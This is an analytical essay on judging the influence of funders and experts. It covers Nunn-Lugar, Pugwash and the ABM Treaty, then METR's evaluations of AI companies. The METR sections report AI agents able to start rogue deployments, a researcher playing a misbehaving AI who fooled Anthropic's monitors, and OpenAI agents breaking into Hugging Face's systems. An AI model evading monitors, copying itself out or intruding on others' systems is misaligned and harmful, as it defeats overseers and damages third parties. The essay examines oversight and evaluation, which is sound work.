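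The senators who sponsored the Nunn-Lugar Act, their aides and the scholars who advised them published accounts of how it came about, so historians can follow its origins almost day by day. Grants in this field seldom leave such a detailed record. In American Diplomacy's *Foundations Can Play a Role in International Peace and Security* (2010), a former MacArthur official who helped give away $50 million between 2002 and 2006 described spending years trying to determine what the grants had achieved.

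The funder now called Coefficient Giving commissioned historians to study past philanthropy so that it could learn from it. For *Nunn-Lugar Report*, Benjamin Soskis (2013) compared the participants' memoirs with the foundations' own reports and academic studies. The report is a literature review, and the funder lists it as one in *History of Philanthropy*, a catalogue published under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Soskis interviewed nobody and had not yet read the Harvard study at the centre of the story.

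### What the foundations paid for

The chain of events begins in 1983, when Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) describes grants for work on arms control, for links between American and Soviet experts, and for American institutions in the field. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. With money from both foundations, Brookings formed a consortium with research centres at Harvard and Stanford. Its members developed the idea of "cooperative security", under which the two powers would guard and reduce their arsenals together.

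The grant records show that the foundations' money came before the scholars' ideas. The foundations' claim to credit therefore passes what Collier calls a hoop test, since it would be false if the ideas had come first. But passing the test does not show what the scholars would have done without the money. Universities pay professors to do research, and Soskis left open whether they could have done some of this work without a foundation.

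In late 1991 a Harvard team led by Ashton Carter completed *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons might fail if the state broke apart. The team recommended American help to keep the weapons safe.

Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, had reached much the same view without it. After the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, Nunn travelled from a conference in Budapest to Moscow, met Gorbachev, and came home convinced that the United States had to help the Soviet government keep control of its weapons. Philanthropy may still have contributed to this conviction, since the Aspen Institute ran the Budapest conference, and Carnegie and MacArthur both supported the institute's seminars for members of Congress.

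### Twelve days in November

Nunn's first attempt to pass a law failed. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid for the Soviet Union, and the two men merged their plans. The White House gave them little support, many members of Congress disliked the idea of foreign aid, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal on 13 November 1991.

Six days later David Hamburg, the president of Carnegie Corporation, brought Carter and two colleagues, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of Brookings, to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. Carter presented the Harvard findings, then stayed to draft a bill with three Senate aides. On 21 November he gave 16 senators the same briefing over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to spend $500 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The MacArthur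 Foundation gives the sum in the final Act as $400 million. Nunn and Lugar wrote that they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly.

Some of Soskis's sources treat the failed proposal as a kind of scientific control. Congress rejected one plan and, within two weeks, passed another with many of the same provisions, and Carter's briefings took place in between. But other things also changed in those two weeks. Lugar's support made the plan bipartisan, and the sponsors narrowed it and presented it as a matter of American security. Congress was also about to adjourn for the year.

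Carter and Perry recalled that some of the senators at the breakfast had motives besides the problem at hand, and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining. Some senators may therefore have traded their votes for favours without necessarily learning anything from the Harvard study.

Soviet officials had been making the same case. Around 24 October, Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister for atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the buildings and money to store and dismantle its warheads, and asked for help. One expert told the political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani, in an interview for a doctoral thesis, that nothing would have happened without the Russians, and Lugar later gave their warnings similar weight. But Mikhailov spoke almost three weeks before Nunn and Aspin gave up, so his warning was not enough by itself.

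The witnesses also disagree on details. Some place the first briefing in Nunn's office and others in Lugar's. Carter and Perry dated the vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day. These slips are harmless, but they show that memoirs can be wrong even when nobody had a reason to distort the facts, and nearly every witness had a reason to distort who deserves the credit.

The best evidence for Carter's influence is Nunn and Lugar's statement that their colleagues changed their minds after learning of the Harvard analysis. It is close to conclusive, but the sponsors were describing other people's reasons. A letter or speech from one of the senators who changed their minds would be better. The evidence that Carter helped to draft the bill is firmer, though Carter and Perry also wrote that Senate aides were already working on a similar scheme.

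Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast", and that the delay could have mattered a great deal while the Soviet state was falling apart. The first conclusion is well supported. The second depends on what the programme did with the time it gained, since passing a law in November would not by itself have secured warehouses by December. If Congress had waited until the spring of 1992, the main loss might have been a delayed signal to anxious Soviet officers and ministers that American help was coming, and nobody knows how much that signal mattered.

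A study of the vote alone would also miss the foundations' later effects. Perry became defence secretary in the Clinton administration and Carter the assistant secretary responsible for the programme, so people the foundations had supported for years went on to run it. Carnegie also paid for a trip to Russia and Ukraine in March 1992, after which the senators persuaded Congress to add housing for displaced officers and other tasks to the programme.

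The foundations' admirers have made bolder claims. A Commonwealth Club profile credits the whole approach to a Harvard-Stanford team funded by private philanthropy. Joel Fleishman, whose 2007 casebook on foundations includes Nunn-Lugar, thought it would be a gross oversimplification to draw a straight line from the grants to the Act. The evidence Soskis collected supports Fleishman's view. The foundations helped to produce a detailed plan and brought its authors together with two senators who wanted one.

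### Counting warheads

The programme, which became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, cost less than $3 billion in its first seven years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*. It reported its progress on a scorecard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces the final edition, from May 2013, which covers the former Soviet Union and Albania and includes these figures:

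| Item | Held around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82.2% |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 71.9% |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 | 76.4% |
| Mobile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 | 54.9% |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 | 100% |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 | 92.9% |

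The percentages are hard to compare between editions because the targets can change. Four months earlier, the January edition of the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), had put the destruction of intercontinental missiles at 87.4% of its target. The agency then destroyed 16 more, but the figure fell to 71.9% because the agency had moved the target date from 2017 to 2018 and raised the target from 1,041 missiles to 1,288.

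The warhead figure is derived from the number of missiles destroyed. In its history of the programme, DTRA writes that destroying 2,531 missiles deactivated "up to 7,616 associated warheads". A deactivated warhead no longer has a missile to carry it, but it may still exist. American contractors helped to separate warheads from missiles and move the warheads to guarded sites in Russia. Speeches and histories that cite such figures have sometimes replaced "deactivated" with "dismantled or eliminated".

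Politicians also treated the count as a measure of safety. Lugar (2005) announced that in 2004 the programme had "reduced threats to the American people" and then listed what it had removed, starting with 312 warheads. But the count can overstate how much the programme improved safety. Russia had agreed in a 1991 treaty to cut its long-range weapons, and many of its missiles were old, so it would have retired some of them without American help. American spending on dismantling may also have freed Russian money for new weapons.

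The largest problem is that the warheads were not equally dangerous. In 1991 Nunn and Carter feared that someone would steal a weapon or that a new state would seize control of one. Suppose one depot holds 1,000 warheads and has a 0.1% chance of a theft each year, while another holds 50 and has a 5% chance. Emptying the first would add 1,000 to the scorecard and lower the yearly chance of a theft by 0.1 percentage points. Halving the risk at the second with better locks and guards would lower it by 2.5 points, 25 times as much, without adding to the warhead count. The scorecard also had a line for improved storage sites, all 24 of which the programme had completed, but that line would count both depots equally.

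In some places, reducing the number of weapons also reduced the danger. *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Bernstein and Wood, 2010) begins with Carter's visits to a base at Pervomaysk in Ukraine, where the Soviet Union had kept missiles with hundreds of warheads aimed at the United States. Removing those missiles helped keep Ukraine from becoming a nuclear state. On the scorecard, a missile destroyed there counts the same as one destroyed at a well-guarded base deep inside Russia.

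### The Academy's criticism

By 2009 the programme had expanded from dismantling weapons to training border guards and improving disease laboratories, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop measures of whether this work was effective. Congress also ordered an outside review, published as the National Academy of Sciences' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012). The reviewing committee did not examine the scorecard because the Pentagon had left it out of its new report. The committee thought the measures for eliminating weapons were reasonable and mostly criticised those for the newer work.

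The Pentagon proposed to track measures such as miles of border with added security, ports improved and personnel trained. The committee called these inputs and asked for evidence of their effects, such as changes in the number of illegal shipments that guards caught. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because if guards catch more shipments, they may have become better at it or there may be more smuggling, and the Pentagon may never know how many shipments got through.

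The committee mainly complained that the Pentagon had not explained how the newer activities were meant to reduce a threat. Its example was a programme to track respiratory disease in East Africa. There may well be a good argument that this makes Americans safer, since a laboratory that tracks disease could also spot a biological attack, but the Pentagon had not made that argument. The committee also objected that the Pentagon gave trivial measures the same weight as critical ones. It concluded that a programme could achieve everything that was easy to measure "and still fail in the engagement".

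The committee called the number of missiles dismantled a direct metric rather than a proxy. That is correct if the aim is to dismantle missiles, but the number is still a proxy for preventing a nuclear attack. The committee acknowledged elsewhere that metrics "cannot measure something that does not happen". A government can only derive proxies from its own model of what causes the danger, so the proxies are no better than the model.

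One study that the committee cited came closer to measuring risk than a count of grants does, because it asked scientists about their willingness to leave. In this survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, published in 2004, about 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Western aid programmes significantly lowered that likelihood. However, the survey recorded only what scientists said they would consider, and the committee warned that respondents to such surveys may be unrepresentative or may say what they think researchers want to hear.

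The committee's most practical proposal was to test the new capabilities in independently designed exercises, as the programme had begun to do with its disease work in Georgia. Border guards and laboratories can learn from a staged outbreak or a planted shipment because they can fail and try again, but such exercises do not measure how likely a real smuggling attempt is.

### Scoring countries

Nunn left the Senate in 1997 and later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) with the broadcaster Ted Turner. Since 2012 NTI has published the Nuclear Security Index, which scores how well countries protect nuclear material instead of counting what they have destroyed. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's grants page, *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, lists $500,000 in 2013 for the index's second edition and a related forum.

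NTI and researchers from the Economist group give each country a score from 0 to 100. For the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, the score for protection against theft combines the amount of material and number of sites, the required security measures, the country's support for international rules, its domestic laws, and conditions such as corruption and political instability. Experts advise on how much each part should count. The researchers rely on published laws and other open sources, without inspecting the sites, and invite governments to correct the results.

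The 2023 edition reported that security was getting worse in many countries with nuclear material or facilities, the first such reversal since the index began. The scorecard could not have shown this decline, because it counts weapons destroyed, and that total can only go up.

The weights address one of the committee's objections, since the index does not treat every indicator as equally important. But they are experts' judgements, and NTI cannot check them against a record of thefts, because known thefts are few and successful ones may stay secret. The index will overrate a country with strict regulations but inattentive guards, and underrate a secretive country with good guards. It is also meant to press governments to improve, which is a sensible use, but a government that wants a better score may find it easier to pass a regulation than to retrain its guards.

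### Pugwash and the anti-missile treaty

The effects of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are harder for historians to trace than those of Nunn-Lugar, because the decisions the conferences may have influenced were made in secret in Moscow. The first conference met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the businessman Cyrus Eaton had a lodge and was willing to pay for the meeting. Scientists from both blocs came as individuals to discuss nuclear weapons in private, an early example of unofficial, or Track II, diplomacy. In 1995 the conferences and their co-founder, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

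Participants have credited the Pugwash conferences with a good deal. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet group, reported to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on fifteen years of Pugwash. According to slides on the website of the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, he traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

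Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in the Moscow archives, made the main scholarly case for the scientists' influence. His 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* argued that networks of scientists and doctors had affected Soviet security policy from the 1950s to the 1990s. A reviewer in *Physics Today* found the argument powerful, noting that officials in both countries had been inclined to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. But in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of newer histories, Evangelista also pointed out the weakness of Millionshchikov's report, which is that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued state support. Hewlett's grantees had the same incentive when they reported on their own targets.

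The ABM Treaty is the best-studied of the six. It limited each side to two small systems for shooting down incoming missiles, and later to one. American scientists objected that such defences would speed up the arms race, because a rival would build more missiles to get through them. They also argued that defences would make it more tempting to strike first in a crisis, because the defences would then have to stop only the few missiles that survived the attack.

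According to Evangelista, American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues of this argument at Pugwash, the Soviet scientists took it to their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits. Rani checked each step of this account separately in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*.

The first link is strong. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings. The Americans brought the argument with them, and Pugwash gave them the contacts to make it in person. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to talk about nuclear policy. Some Soviet citizens did come to oppose missile defences by thinking it through themselves and reading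 American publications, so a few of the converts might have changed their minds anyway.

There is much less evidence on whether the scientists persuaded their government. They knew people close to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and at least one participant worked for the KGB and could have reported directly to the leadership. But hardly any record survives of a scientist making the case to a leader. Rani reasonably does not count this against the claim, because Soviet advice on arms control was secret and most of it would be missing from the files whether or not the claim is true.

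Evangelista also relied on Soviet officials' coming to use the strategic argument themselves. Rani thought this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the officials may have borrowed American terms to show that they were ready to negotiate. Suppose they were 80% likely to talk this way if the scientists had convinced them and 60% likely if not. Hearing them talk this way should then raise the probability that the scientists had convinced them from 50% to only 57%.

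How much credit the scientists deserve depends on what Soviet leaders thought of their own missile defences. If their advisers had already told them that the technology would not work, they lost little by giving it up and gained a treaty that Brezhnev wanted. If they still had hopes for it, they needed a reason to stop, and the scientists had supplied one. Rani thought the two possibilities about equally likely but still called the case a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy. One reader objected that the label did not fit the odds, and the reader was right if "big win" means a proven success. But a roughly even chance of having changed a superpower's decision would still be remarkable for a group of scientists with little money.

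American motives also complicate the story. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration sought the treaty for several reasons, including an advantage over the Soviet Union. The scientists' argument about stability was only one reason the two governments wanted a deal.

### A wider case, with poorer records

The historian Paul Rubinson surveyed the rest of the literature for the funder that had commissioned Soskis. In *Pugwash literature review* (2019), he identified some obstacles to judging the group's influence, including the privacy of its meetings and its complicated structure. Clavarino adds another obstacle in the 2019 discussion, which is that many of the works on Pugwash are by its co-founder, Rotblat. She also points out that governments tried to use the scientists for their own ends, so influence could run in the opposite direction.

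In his summary of Rubinson's survey, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, Holden Karnofsky judges the evidence for Pugwash's influence fairly strong. People who took part in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties credited Pugwash directly. Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in forming his views against nuclear weapons, and two of his advisers had attended the conferences. This is better testimony than Millionshchikov's, because Gorbachev made the decisions and was describing his own influences. But he was talking to the founder of Pugwash and may have been exaggerating out of courtesy, and the wider anti-nuclear movement had influenced him as well.

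Karnofsky was struck by how little Pugwash cost. Its American branch wanted $50,000 for 1963, roughly $500,000 in 2019 money, and in most years managed on about half that. The organisation gave up Eaton's money after his friendship with Nikita Khrushchev and his Lenin Peace Prize exposed it to attacks from anti-communists, and it then struggled to replace him. Karnofsky doubted that a funder in 2019 would find such a cheap opportunity, since a series of talks between leading scientists would now have little trouble raising that sum.

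Historians' choice of cases also matters. Rani picked Pugwash because it was prominent and probably successful, and defended the choice by arguing that most of the benefit of such work may come from a few large wins. That is a fair reason to study the best case closely, but a funder also needs to know how many dialogues achieved nothing, and historians write fewer books about those.

### From a decision to the odds of war

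Process tracing works best on decisions, because they leave records. Soskis was able to narrow the doubt about Nunn-Lugar to a few weeks in 1991 and a handful of people. Hardly any of the Soviet papers that might make this possible for Pugwash have come to light.

Rani thought that the ABM Treaty had directly lowered the risk of war only a little. The Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither government had been about to build a defence against a full-scale attack. The limits on offensive missiles that the two sides agreed at the same time probably did more to slow the arms race, but Rani saw little sign that Pugwash had influenced them. The treaty may also have made later negotiations easier and each side's intentions clearer. Those benefits could be larger than the direct one, but they are even harder to trace. The Wilson Center reports that some analysts question whether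 private groups can bring about real reductions in nuclear risk at all.

If new Soviet papers raised from 50% to 95% the probability that the scientists had tipped the decision, a historian's estimate of the danger that Pugwash removed would not double. But two experts' estimates of how much the treaty reduced the yearly risk of war may differ by a factor of a hundred. A third expert, who thinks that working defences would have made both countries safer, will count the treaty as a loss.

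Historians can trace the effects of Nunn-Lugar one step further than those of Pugwash, because Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory, and American money was one of the inducements. Researchers can study how much the money influenced each government. If it mattered a great deal, the programme helped to prevent three more nuclear states, a result much closer to its goal than a count of empty silos. But this would still not show how the programme affected the risk of war, and since Russia's invasion in 2022 many Ukrainians have argued that their country would have been safer if it had kept the weapons.

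## METR: judging influence by whether AI companies adopt the work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and studies whether the companies that build them could keep them under control. The AI companies it advises publish their safety policies, so METR can soon find out whether they have taken its advice. Historians of Pugwash, by contrast, still lack the Soviet papers that might show whether scientists changed a government's mind.

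METR began as ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. It became independent and took its present name in late 2023. Its staff worry that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than humans. METR says this could happen by accident if decision-makers don't see the danger coming, or if some see it but fail to agree on what to do. It wants to give the world "evidence-backed early warnings" and ways to verify what AI developers are doing about the risk. Its strategy depends on someone measuring the danger in time and on companies or governments acting on the measurement.

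### From a test to a pause

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the team was still called ARC Evals, explains how measurements were supposed to lead to action. A responsible scaling policy is a company's public statement of which AI abilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would stop to improve them. The company names the abilities that would be too dangerous and regularly tests its systems for early signs of them. If a system comes close to having one, the company strengthens its protections, and if it cannot do so in time, it pauses. Outsiders must be able to check that the company has followed its policy.

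One example was a system that could obtain money and computers, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. A company with such a system would need security good enough to stop thieves, or the system itself, from moving it elsewhere. Otherwise the company would have to confine the system to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both.

METR expected that both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could accept a rule that halted AI development only when tests found something alarming. It hoped that more than one company would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators would eventually borrow the practices that worked. It did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and in October 2023 it amended its page on the policies because some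 readers worried that people would see them as a good substitute for regulation.

A policy of this kind lowers the risk only if every step works. Suppose tests catch four in five dangerous systems, the company acts on half of the warnings, and half of its responses are good enough. The policy then prevents one in five disasters. If the company acts on only one in ten warnings, the policy prevents one in twenty-five, even though the tests are just as good and the company still has a policy.

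### What METR can count

Several signs suggest that AI companies and governments use METR's work. METR wrote in a job advertisement that the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all credited or endorsed its work on scaling policies, that policymakers cited its research, and that several leading companies were building their own evaluation teams, inspired by METR. OpenAI lists METR's "time horizon", a measure of how long a task an AI system can complete, among the outside tests it used for its GPT-5 model. METR also advises the European Union's AI Office, and its *Progress Report* (2025) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute had tested monitoring systems on one of METR's datasets.

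These are all outcomes, and each of them can improve while the danger stays the same or grows.

| Sign of influence | How it could improve without lowering the risk |
|---|---|
| More companies publish safety policies | The policies are vague, or companies weaken them later |
| Governments cite METR's work | Officials quote a finding and change no rules |
| Companies give METR more access | AI systems become dangerous faster than METR can examine them |
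| Companies use METR's measurements | A company measures an ability accurately and carries on regardless |

Growing danger may even improve some of these signs, since frightened officials and embarrassed companies both have reason to call in an evaluator. It would be better evidence if a company delayed a model or repaired a safeguard because of something METR found.

Some of METR's work could produce such evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI system, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A company can fix a monitor and invite the researcher to attack it again, which gives METR the kind of feedback that Nunn-Lugar's staff got from staged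 outbreaks. METR's report to its donors does not say whether Anthropic changed anything afterwards.

### Twelve policies

The first part of the 2023 forecast came true. Anthropic published its policy that September and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December of that year, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

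METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published no safety framework, among them Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. It also lists IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. If a disaster at one company can harm everyone, the care taken by twelve companies does not remove the risk from a careless one.

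It is uncertain how much of the spread METR caused. It had been consulting several parties about such policies before it published its proposal, and three of the leading companies acknowledged its work. This is good evidence that METR influenced what the policies contained, but weaker evidence that there would have been no policies without it, because a company can easily acknowledge someone's work. By September 2023 a British cabinet minister and a Californian state senator had also spoken publicly of responsible scaling, and it took an international summit to obtain the sixteen promises. Under this much pressure, companies might have published something anyway, though perhaps without limits tied to tests.

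METR states on its lists of policies that it hopes to make the policies easier to compare and criticise, and that including a document does not mean endorsing it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

METR's proposal depended most on what a company would do after a warning. Anthropic had committed to pause if its protections fell behind its models' abilities. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors carried on.

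Anthropic mainly argued that the world would be no safer if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. It added that no company could meet the most demanding safeguards alone, and that governments had shown little interest in regulation. It committed instead to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and having outsiders review some of them.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, found the change understandable but feared that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the abandoned commitment.

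The 2023 proposal anticipated Anthropic's problem. It said that a company might in some circumstances continue its work if it had tried everything else and thought its rivals were creating unacceptable risks. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Such an announcement would have been a stronger warning than any test result, but Anthropic rewrote its policy before the occasion arose and so never had to make one.

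The decision did not affect any of the signs in the table. Anthropic still had a published policy, still cited outside evaluators and was about to give METR more access. In my example's terms, it had lowered the proportion of warnings that would lead to a pause. METR could not measure that change because no company had yet had to choose whether to pause.

METR did have a chance to influence the new reports. In May 2026 METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section of Anthropic's February report, and the second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR also now describes its own work differently. It says it "prototyped" the policies in the past, and defines its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about AI systems, their risks and the measures meant to contain them.

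### A warning and a breach

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to assess whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the most capable models they were using internally. METR concluded that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a determined investigation, but expected this to become less certain within months.

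That summer OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had a published safety policy, used METR's measurements and had let METR test several models before release, but none of this prevented the breach. METR investigated the incident and published its findings in August. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that other admissions of misbehaving systems followed, and that California later sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

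The breach persuaded companies to act, which three years of policies had not obviously done. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reported in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed part of their training to improve safety. Cotra links the slowdowns to the incidents and does not mention a threshold in either company's policy.

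METR can reasonably claim to have contributed, since its investigation revealed details that OpenAI might have kept private. But the story might have come out without METR, because Hugging Face was a victim and could complain. A process-tracing study would need to establish what the companies' leaders had read and decided before METR's findings appeared.

### Access on the companies' terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry slowdown and stronger outside assessment. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both companies signed an accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with independent evaluators.

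Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive such access. It said that evaluators needed expertise and independence from the company, and that it wanted them to publish evidence because it could not make all the relevant information public itself.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the terms gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals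 were justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. METR got its terms after difficult negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. The companies also choose who evaluates them.

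Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought the comparison worked against the company, because large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people would struggle just to read a large AI company's internal documents. In his experience, a small team finds real problems in the areas it has time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance", but he still preferred the arrangement to none.

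OpenAI's agreements came a month later and were narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, including METR. METR was to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest current training run of one kind, and perhaps to test its monitoring systems later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this was less than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments, a check that the 2023 proposal had called accountability.

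Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further complaints that no assessor could read the staff's internal messages and that Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, had to involve OpenAI before talking in depth with employees whom the company had not approved in advance. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

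Comparing what METR asked for with what it got is more useful than counting the companies that gave it access, which would make the two agreements look equal. Just before Anthropic's announcement, METR published a list of requests that included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's published terms meet much of that list, while OpenAI's cover a single training run, with a second assessment still to be agreed.

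### The missing evidence

A separate investigation of Anthropic, begun before the October agreement, tested whether publication rights were enough. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The result matters because a company whose AI systems rapidly improve their successors may have little time to respond to a warning.

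In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. METR could state its main conclusions freely. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold anything that could speed up other developers.

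METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, came closest to testing the original theory of change. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold in its policy. Cotra went further in a comment that appears in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the company seemed to have already passed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

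Under the 2023 proposal, a company that crossed a limit was supposed to strengthen its protections or pause. Here the evaluator and the company could disagree about whether the company had crossed it, and outsiders could not settle the matter without seeing the evidence. Anthropic still decided what to do next. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He promised new safety measures and a report on where the company stood relative to its own policy.

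McCandlish's argument has some merit, since a detailed account of what made Anthropic faster could raise the risk that METR wants to lower. But the same argument would justify redacting most of the evidence relevant to that risk, and those redactions would also protect Anthropic's commercial position. Outsiders cannot tell how much safety and commercial interests each contributed to a particular redaction.

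### Who pays METR

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates and depends on donations. Its supporters have included the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It refuses gifts that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct, which rules out potential donors with both money and an interest in the subject. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

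Hansmann's theory of contract failure explains the policy. If Anthropic paid for its own evaluation, readers could not tell whether the evaluation was honest or biased in Anthropic's favour. METR's donors have no product to sell, and METR can publish an unwelcome finding without losing a fee.

METR still needs access that only the AI companies can provide. They give it extensive free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and they decide whether it sees unreleased models. METR can replace a lost donor more easily than it can replace access to a company's internal data. Anthropic says that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the companies they evaluate, and METR is more clearly independent financially than operationally.

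The British AI Security Institute both funds METR and works with it as a partner, so its use of METR's work is somewhat weaker evidence of influence than a citation from a government with no such connection. Donors also cannot see all of the evidence. METR (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality for information about METR's relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding. In the most sensitive cases, METR tells only the researchers involved which developer they are working with. Companies would be unlikely to share unreleased models on other terms, but this means outsiders have to trust METR about part of the record they might use to judge it.

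### Lending reassurance

The most serious objection to METR's strategy is that its involvement may reassure people who ought to be worried. A company can tell investors and legislators that independent experts examine its work, and most of them will never read the redaction notice. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported on it, so a respected evaluator's approval would clearly have been useful. If METR's involvement also persuades governments that regulation can wait, it could raise the risk of catastrophe even if every METR report is accurate. Critics who want development to stop altogether, such as MIRI, have a further reason to dislike evaluations that help it continue.

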